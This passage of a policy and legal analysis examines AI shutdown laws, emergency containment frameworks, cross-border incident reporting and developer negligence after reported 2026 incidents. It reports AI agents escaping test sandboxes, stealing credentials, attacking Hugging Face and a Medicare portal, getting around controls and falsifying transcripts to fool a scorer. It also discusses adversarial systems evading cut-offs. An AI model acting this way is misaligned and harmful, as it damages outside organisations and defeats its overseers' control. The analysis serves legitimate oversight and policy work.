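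Outside tests, the bill's trigger is very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, however little harm it causes. A customer-service agent that handed out unauthorised refunds might qualify, even though the bill could miss 700 agents attacking another company.

The FRONTIER Act fits the facts better, because its emergency section expressly covers internal use and has no exemption for testing. Like SB 53, it would apply only if the research model was above the computing threshold. The Secretary would also have needed to show an imminent catastrophic risk. On 21 July the Secretary would have had a fair case for a provisional order, since the agents had stolen credentials from several organisations and some were still active. By August there was little basis for a final order, because OpenAI had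 shut down every version it knew of, and the Secretary must rescind an order once the risk has gone.

Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold, and no leading AI company has disclosed an incident that reached it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The test is future risk, so a small past loss doesn't rule out an order. But a judge in July would have had to infer from stolen credentials and copied files that a billion-dollar loss was possible.

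The Senate proposals wouldn't have helped much either. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to give humans a way to shut down their systems, which OpenAI already had. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The House version would stop all training of models at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. If OpenAI's model was that large, the bill would have interrupted its further training, but the reported terms would not clearly have stopped OpenAI from testing a model it had already trained.

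A better trigger would be an event that a company or an official can observe quickly. LawAI's proposed list of reportable events would work here too. If a model has broken out of its test environment or attacked an outsider's computers without permission, the government could order the company to stop that activity for a few days, even if it began as a test. Nobody would have to estimate whether the next attack would cost a billion dollars. A longer or broader order could still require evidence of a much greater danger.

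### California's plan and the dispute over preemption

California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California, companies would also have to develop verified shutdown protocols, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the paper with advice from four outside experts, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson.

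The state needs legislation to do any of this. If the bill defines an emergency by deaths or damage, as SB 53 does for most of its critical safety incidents, it will leave the same gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state's courts could enforce an order against them even if the model ran on servers elsewhere.

Congress could make the plan much less useful by preempting state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling the public or the state about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the Act targets, so "new" seems to include obligations that states have already enacted.

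Shutdown orders are not on that list, and the clause that makes the Secretary's power exclusive applies only to federal officials, so California could argue that its own stop order would still be valid. A developer would reply that two governments can't both manage the same emergency, and a court might agree. Even if California won, it could no longer require the incident reports and independent tests that would help it decide when to use the power. Verified shutdown protocols might also count as outside verification, which the bill reserves to the federal government.

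Supporters of a single federal power reasonably argue that a model runs in every state at once, so a shutdown ordered in Sacramento would also affect a hospital in Ohio that had no say in it. Fifty states with separate powers could also issue contradictory orders. But these are better reasons to coordinate shutdowns than to prevent a state from learning about incidents.

The bill may lose its preemption clause. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published an outline that would make the federal rules a floor, so stricter state laws could continue. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would also reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Anthropic's draft would override some state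 laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law.

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees. Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in November. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026), and the Sanders and Casar bills remained in committee. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before January.

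Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if every member votes. Donald Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". A shutdown law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes. Both H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act have Republican sponsors, which makes them more likely to succeed than a general pause on AI development.

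### Objections to a shutdown power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches without settling who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This is fair criticism of a bill that only requires a kill switch. The FRONTIER Act specifies most of these details, though its choices are open to dispute.

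Stop orders are harder to enforce once a model's weights have been copied. An order binds the developer, but anyone who has downloaded published weights can keep running the model, and a thief with stolen weights won't obey the order. The FRONTIER Act binds people who knowingly help a developer defy an order, which would not include someone with no connection to the developer. A system that no operator can control needs a different kind of response. This problem mattered little in July, when the models that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

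Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature for almost the opposite reason. He told NBC that AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" do not exist yet, and Giella reports that he would rather require monitoring. The July attack partly supports him. OpenAI's agents took over another company's computers, but OpenAI could turn them off once it understood what was happening, so better monitoring would have helped more than a government order. But monitoring only helps if someone acts on it, and nobody acted on the alert in June.

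Shutting down a widely used model could also do harm. If a hospital schedules its operating theatres with a model, or a bank uses one to detect fraud, a shutdown order could disrupt that work within an hour. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary, when writing the shutdown rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. After an order, the company must notify users as far as practicable.

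The best reply is that an order should stop no more than it has to. The FRONTIER Act allows, but does not require, orders that cover only certain users, purposes or channels, or that apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. H.R. 9917 requires a "proportionate" measure, which comes close, but neither bill requires the Secretary to choose the least restrictive measure that would work. A narrow order would have been easy to write in July. No customer was using the research model, so the government could have stopped OpenAI's cyber tests without interrupting anyone's service.

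Companies also need to practise shutdowns. H.R. 9917 requires them to maintain a technical capability to shut down, but it doesn't require drills, and the government checks compliance only after an order. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month because a generator that has never run under load may fail in an emergency. A rehearsed shutdown would show whether customers' backups work and whether the company can find every copy of its model. OpenAI needed four extra days to find the last copy. California's proposal for verified protocols could include such rehearsals.

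A president could use a new stop order for political ends, such as punishing a critic or delaying a product that competes with a friend's. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and restricted the company's two best models in June. The timing doesn't show that the restriction was retaliation, but Anthropic had little chance to test the government's reasons in court. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would be especially open to abuse, because it needs only a preliminary determination, the Secretary doesn't have to publish it, and no court could review its factual basis for weeks.

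The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. The order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause probably would not have prevented the June suspension, because the Commerce Department could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as keeping military technology from a foreign country. Anthropic's draft would go further by barring every agency except Commerce from suspending a model and requiring Commerce to persuade a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, but it is a good protection against abuse. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge's approval within a few days.

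A government could also abuse the power by refusing to use it. Each federal bill lets an official issue an order but doesn't require one, and Trump has dismissed people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to CNA. The FRONTIER Act would make a refusal harder to hide in some cases, because an independent verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But the rule applies only to the very largest developers, and the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted only about that long.

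Some orders will be mistakes. Both OpenAI and Anthropic misunderstood their own incidents at first, and an official with less information would do no better. Neither House bill compensates a company or its customers for a wrong order. Automatic expiry limits the harm from an error, because the government has to make its case again or let the model return. The FRONTIER Act also gives the Secretary only 14 days to answer a company that asks for an order to be lifted. H.R. 9917 would be considerably safer if its orders expired automatically too.

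### Aircraft groundings and trading halts

Aviation regulators have long had this kind of power. In January 2013, two Boeing 787 batteries failed within about ten days. Nobody died, but the FAA ordered US airlines to stop flying the 787, and it let them resume in April after Boeing had redesigned the battery system. The FAA acted on near misses, without waiting for a crash or predicting how many people the next fire would kill, which makes its approach a better model for AI than a threshold of 50 casualties.

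The FAA was slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. After a crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the agency estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It issued instructions to pilots and left the aircraft in service. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft after the first crash but chose not to use it. Other countries could protect their own passengers without the FAA's permission, which is a strong reason not to give one federal official the only power to stop an AI model.

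Aviation law also has a better appeal process than H.R. 9917. When the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and gets a decision within five days. The National Transportation Safety Board makes that decision and can put the order on hold. H.R. 9917 has the same time limits, but the company would have to appeal to the Secretary who issued the order.

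Grounding a type of aircraft is easier than shutting down an AI system in that airlines can usually move passengers to another type, and a grounded plane stays on the tarmac. But groundings are too slow a model for responding to an attack that spreads through a company's systems in 13 hours. Stock exchanges have a faster method. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops across the American market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. No official has to decide that there is an emergency, because regulators agreed on the thresholds beforehand. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020.

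A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced similar halts, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down faster. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended the system. AI agents might also stay just below a threshold or try to disable the cut-off, so it would have to run on equipment they can't reach.

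In a cyber test, the company's equipment could automatically stop the run and save the logs whenever the test environment connects to an outside address that the company hasn't approved. False alarms would be common, but restarting a test costs far less than closing a stock market. A working cut-off would have stopped OpenAI's agents in May, before anyone had to interpret an alert. Someone would still have to decide when to restart. OpenAI made that decision alone in July, though a regulator would have had time to review it.

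## Emergency response when a shutdown is not enough

A stop order requires a developer to switch off its own machines. It does nothing about copies of the model on other people's machines, or about damage that has already spread beyond the developer's network. For instance, switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the outside systems that had already run it. Someone would still have had to find and clean those systems.

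An authority facing an AI incident that a shutdown alone cannot resolve has to recognise what is happening, decide who needs to know, contain the system, keep essential services running, and then repair the damage. Much of this resembles the response to an ordinary computer virus. But an AI agent can change its methods when people try to remove it, and there may be no criminal to arrest or foreign government to negotiate with.

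### Recognising and escalating an emergency

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Unlike the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, this one doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly, so an emergency team using it could act while control was still easy to regain.

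Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs, and experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control. Detection depends mostly on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Open models are even harder to monitor, because people can modify them and run them where nobody is watching.

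Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols, and to prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. They also want governments to track computing resources, protect employees who report dangers, and consider mandatory reporting. Most of this needs no new law. OpenAI, for example, could have had a rehearsed protocol in place for the alert of 27 June without one. Mandatory reporting would need a statute, and so would tracking computing resources if cloud companies refused to share their records.

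### Containing a system that has spread

Gruetzemacher focuses on what happens after an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework covers only catastrophes, which he divides by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. No response plan helps when regaining control is impossible, so he would spend money beforehand to make those cases less likely.

Where recovery is possible, the right response depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. In what he calls adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to each countermeasure, so officials have to escalate in planned steps. In accidental loss of control, circumstances cause the failure, and breaking the connection between the systems involved ends it, so the automatic cut-offs he calls circuit breakers are more suitable. He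 gives examples for three levels of severity.

| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
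| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent an existential disaster | Shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

Containment means cutting the system off from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. It can succeed even if the system survives, as long as the system can no longer operate freely. Responders then have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because the system could have left dormant copies on other devices that would restart once the network came back.

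The attack on Hugging Face was far too small for this framework, but it shows how hard the first classification could be. OpenAI's agents got around controls and falsified some of their transcripts, which looks adversarial, but they were trying to fool a scorer, and much of their coordination depended on one message board. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap. Since responders won't know a system's motives in the first hour, they would do better to use the automatic cut-off first and treat anything that gets around it as adversarial.

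He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that the response should work even if both function poorly. That is plausible for the Class 0 measures, which cause little disruption, but much less plausible for shutting down a national network, because no sensible official would order that without good evidence.

His case for resilience is stronger. Backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order one. He also proposes physical shutdown controls at energy facilities, and hardware that refuses to run autonomous systems without cryptographic authorisation. He thinks such measures would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, which is speculative. But backup supplies would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they would be useful even if he is wrong about deterrence.

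### Powers that officials lack

A company can isolate its own system, and a cloud provider can usually close a customer's account under its contract. Officials need legal authority when the owner of a machine refuses to help, can't be found, or doesn't know that an AI system is running on it.

American courts have let the government remove malicious code from private computers. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' software from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without asking the owners. But a federal search warrant requires evidence of a crime, and a person must have acted knowingly or intentionally to commit the main computer crimes. If nobody intended an AI agent to break into a computer, a judge might find no crime to support the warrant. A short amendment could solve this by allowing a warrant to remove an AI agent's code regardless of anyone's intent.

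Emergency powers over infrastructure are less suited to this problem. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one, and an agent with no state behind it would not clearly count as either. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders after the President declares a grid security emergency, but these orders are meant to keep the grid reliable, so they would not obviously allow the Secretary to cut power to a data centre whose model posed no threat to the grid.

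Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a broader power. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days. The Act can cover a serious AI emergency without mentioning AI. Neither the Act nor the American laws would let officials physically disconnect a server in another country without that country's help.

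Emergency powers to disconnect machines or delete code should be narrow, because governments could use broad ones to shut down the internet. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the Chinese authorities cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. A safer law would let officials disconnect identified machines or delete identified code, for a few days, with a judge's approval soon afterwards. That would cover the most likely emergencies.

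### Keeping services running

A government can limit the harm its own precautions cause, as Britain did after a cyberattack on its Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026. Officials took online services down and had not restored them by 1 December, but pension and welfare payments continued (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government had not said whether an AI agent carried out the attack or people used AI tools.

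Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited "a well-rehearsed plan". This was probably a plan for cyberattacks in general, because seven weeks earlier Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, had told Parliament that the government was taking its "first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm. A general plan can keep pension payments going whatever caused the outage, but it may not cover how to find the remaining copies of an agent.

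### How China's emergency system could take in AI

China has an established emergency system it could extend to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then monitor for warning signs, respond when an emergency happens, and finally help the area recover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

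Zhang and colleagues would add frontier safety policies, which resemble the frameworks that California requires. A developer would announce in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would trigger a stronger response, and which safeguards it would then apply. Writing the policy is part of the prevention phase, and running the tests at set intervals is part of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both the policies and the evaluations of catastrophic risk, because China's existing rules mostly address content and ordinary security.

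The proposal could give officials earlier warning, and they would not have to invent a chain of command during a crisis. But it compares its aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so the policies add little to the response and recovery phases. They would also miss the failures of July 2026 if they triggered only on a model's capabilities, because OpenAI already knew that its models could hack but didn't know that they had got out.

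### When one country should alert others

A country with a good emergency plan can still tell its neighbours about an incident too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response.

An official first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls under an exclusion, such as one for military systems. The official then escalates three kinds of event immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of a model's weights from its developer, and the developer's loss of control. This rule is based on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report after a single case.

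For anything else, the official checks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if it does, assesses them together. The official then considers how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others. To judge permanence, the official asks whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems or countries. The outcome for each incident is "escalate", "alert" or "discard", where an alert means sharing information or offering support.

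Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The team discarded an alleged ricin plot, even though help with such weapons is an immediate trigger, perhaps because the link to AI was uncertain. Ten incidents chosen by the framework's designers can't show how often it would raise false alarms.

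The criterion about shared causes looks most useful for agents. An intrusion into a government statistics site seems trivial on its own, but grouped with the RubyGems attack and the earlier escapes onto the internet, it would have suggested by June that OpenAI's isolation of its agents was failing. To see that pattern, however, somebody has to receive reports from several countries. Governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency, but no international body receives equivalent reports about AI.

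### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that news of the breach spread slowly.

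| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia finds the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

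OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the break-in, counting from the American date, by writing to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. The agent had read program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach, but a reporting deadline could have prevented most of the 29-day delay that followed. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least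 five Australian government websites, and it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also said that OpenAI had begun monitoring its training runs in real time, which let it report a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That weakens the argument that a developer needs a month to find out what happened.

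### Which country's law required notice

Australian law probably did not require anyone to report the incident. Existing duties fall mainly on the organisation that suffers a breach. Services Australia has 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information, a limit it has often missed, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. But the duty to notify belongs to Services Australia, and the AI agent apparently reached no personal information. The 72-hour deadline in the Cyber Security Act 2024 applies to ransom payments (Protiviti, 2026), and nobody paid a ransom.

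The foreign laws were no more useful. California's SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt, and the EU's AI Act probably did not cover an unreleased model. Even if both laws had applied, OpenAI would have reported to offices in Sacramento and Brussels. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those with whom California may share a report.

International law adds little. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in Albanian waters. By analogy, the United States might have had to warn Australia about a danger from US territory, but only if the US government knew of it. That duty would fall on the government, so OpenAI could have kept the danger from both governments without breaching it.

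A developer that reasonably believes its agent has broken into a foreign system should have to tell the system's operator and a named government contact in that country within about two days, but no rule now requires this. The contact should answer at any hour, because a public inbox that staff check once a day is not enough for a sudden harm. The United States and Australia already belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact available around the clock for criminal investigations, so they could give the same office this job.

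### What Australia did next

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. It promised a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to meet safety obligations, refuse independent checks or don't report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by a company's AI model.

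As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation on reporting covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, which makes it broader than SB 53. But it only calls for the government to "consider" such a duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations contain no rule and no start date. The government plans legislation for 2027. It has not released the full review, so outsiders can't tell whether the review dealt with the five days between OpenAI's email and the closure of the portal.

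The new safeguards will apply to AI companies "when operating in Australia", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). That gives Australia leverage over OpenAI, which wants Australian customers. Australia would have much less leverage over a developer that sold nothing there, even though that developer's agents could attack Australian computers just as easily.

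### The US–China incident channel

At their September summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted at the time, in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the summit produced plans for the channel but no formal AI agreement. By 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

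The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result that the American side announced was that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two countries still had to settle the details of the channel. They may get another chance to do so in December, when the leaders are expected to meet in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

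A line of communication also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Agreed triggers would help, because officials who must report an event have less room to stay silent for political reasons. The three immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose, plus an autonomous attack on a system in the other country, would be a reasonable start.

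Governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of. The US government could not have warned anyone about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it, and a channel to the Chinese government would not have helped Australia. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Burnham wants a wider agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and his proposed "Manchester Compact" includes quick incident reporting by developers.

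Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, which makes a broad treaty unlikely. A duty to warn would be a much smaller commitment. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. It requires a country to tell others promptly about a release of radiation that could reach them, but lets each country decide how to regulate its own reactors.

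## Suing a developer for negligence or a defective product

After an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has to investigate, restore its data and replace its passwords, and it will probably want the developer to pay. Hugging Face had such costs in July 2026 and could try to recover them from OpenAI under private law, the rules that let people and companies claim compensation from one another. It would argue either that OpenAI was negligent or that the agents were a defective product. Solicitors Journal found no court decision that directly addresses AI agents, so predictions about both claims rest on older cases.

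A contract would make the claim simpler, because companies that build, supply and use an AI system can agree beforehand who pays if it causes harm. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could also check whether the attack broke its terms of service. Most victims will have no agreement to rely on. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of an invented target, and victims hit by accident will mostly have no prior relationship with the developer.

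### Duty of care and the defence that the AI acted alone

A negligence claim succeeds only if the developer owed the victim a duty to take care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The duty should be fairly easy to establish for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, at least where the agents damaged something. According to an analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 316*, people in California are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it owed outsiders no duty of care, because it ran the agents itself, told them to attack software and switched off some of their safeguards.

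English law leads to a similar result. On 7 July 2026, four days before the attack began, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for harm from AI, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its statements don't bind the courts, but Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the earlier ones.

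Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". But the taskforce thought a developer was unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. This limit on liability for misuse would not have protected OpenAI in July, because no customer or criminal was directing the agents.

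California's AB 316 has also, since 1 January 2026, barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, had in mind chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the wording also covers agents that hack companies.

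AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court could never have ordered the agents to pay instead of OpenAI. The law is more useful on causation. If an independent person deliberately does something harmful and unexpected after a company's mistake, courts sometimes decide that this person's act, rather than the mistake, was the legal cause of the harm. AB 316 should stop a developer from treating its own agent as that independent person. But the statute's text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows the developer to present evidence about causation and foreseeability and to blame other people or companies. OpenAI could therefore still argue that nobody would have expected its agents to act as they did.

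### The Learned Hand test

To decide whether a company breached its duty, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The formula comes from a 1947 case in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He reasoned that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L:

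B < P × L

Suppose a developer plans 100,000 test runs. For $1 million, it could hire an outsider to check that the agents can't reach the internet. Suppose also that this check would prevent every break-in, and that each break-in would cost the victim $5 million. The rate of break-ins then determines whether the developer has to pay for the check, and Anthropic's two searches of its own records produced very different rates.

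| Rate of break-ins | Expected number in 100,000 runs | Expected loss | Does the test require the $1 million check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 per 100,000, from Anthropic's July review | 2 | $10 million | Yes |
| About 8 per billion, from its wider search | 0.0008 | $4,000 | No |

The precaution and the size of the harm are the same in both rows. A victim's lawyer would use the first rate, and the developer's lawyer would use the second. The first is better here because it comes from evaluation runs.

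Even the first rate is only an average, and a court has to consider what the company knew at the time. Before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, agents had reached the internet in May, exchanged messages in June and caused an outage on 4 July. Suppose keeping the tests stopped for another week would have cost $500,000, and a break-in would again cost $5 million. The pause would have been worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the weaknesses it found, so the remaining risk looked small. But after two months of failures, a jury could reasonably find that the pause would have lowered the risk by more than 10 points.

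Estimating the probability causes the most trouble when the possible harm is enormous. The formula uses the loss that a careful company would have foreseen, so a victim can cite disasters that didn't happen. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss would justify spending up to $1 million on precautions, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify only $1,000. No developer has enough test runs to show which of those probabilities is right.

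The cost of a precaution can be uncertain too. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that nobody can say what it would cost to ensure that a neural network with billions of parameters never goes wrong in unusual situations. Courts may then rely on hindsight and assume that any accident proves somebody was careless. The uncertainty is a serious problem for a victim who argues that OpenAI should have trained its models differently, but much less so for one who argues that it should have stopped a test or disconnected a network, since engineers can estimate the cost of either.

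### How each incident makes the next one foreseeable

Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that the law professor Anat Lior doubts foreseeability works well for AI, because it is hard to know what kinds of harm to expect. But courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. OpenAI had to predict only that agents ordered to hack might hack an outsider if they got online, not that one would find login credentials in a public dataset.

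That prediction became easier during 2026. Anthropic would have its best defence for the January break-in, because no developer had disclosed anything similar by then. Even so, a jury might think that anyone who tells a model to attack a target should check whether the model can reach real targets. OpenAI's position in July was weaker because of its own earlier warnings. By the end of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made public disclosures, so a developer whose agents later escaped in the same way could hardly claim that the escape was unforeseeable.

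Htin would build on this by requiring deployers to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a type of failure appeared in the database, developers would have to guard against it and could not plead ignorance. California's incident reports serve this purpose poorly because they are confidential, so for now developers learn about failures at other companies mostly from what those companies choose to publish.

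Voluntary safety standards can also affect what a court considers reasonable. A report quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) explains that if most companies in an industry take a certain precaution, a company that skips it looks careless. Htin emphasises the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He thinks courts should presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard.

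American courts don't currently apply that presumption. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow the NIST framework, but the protection applies when the state enforces that law and would not defeat a victim's negligence claim. A standard is usually just evidence that a jury can weigh. Hugging Face could also use the safety framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53. If OpenAI had promised to isolate its tests and didn't, that would help show a lack of care. After September, victims could also point to the White House accord, which has no legal force but shows what six leading companies thought they could reasonably do.

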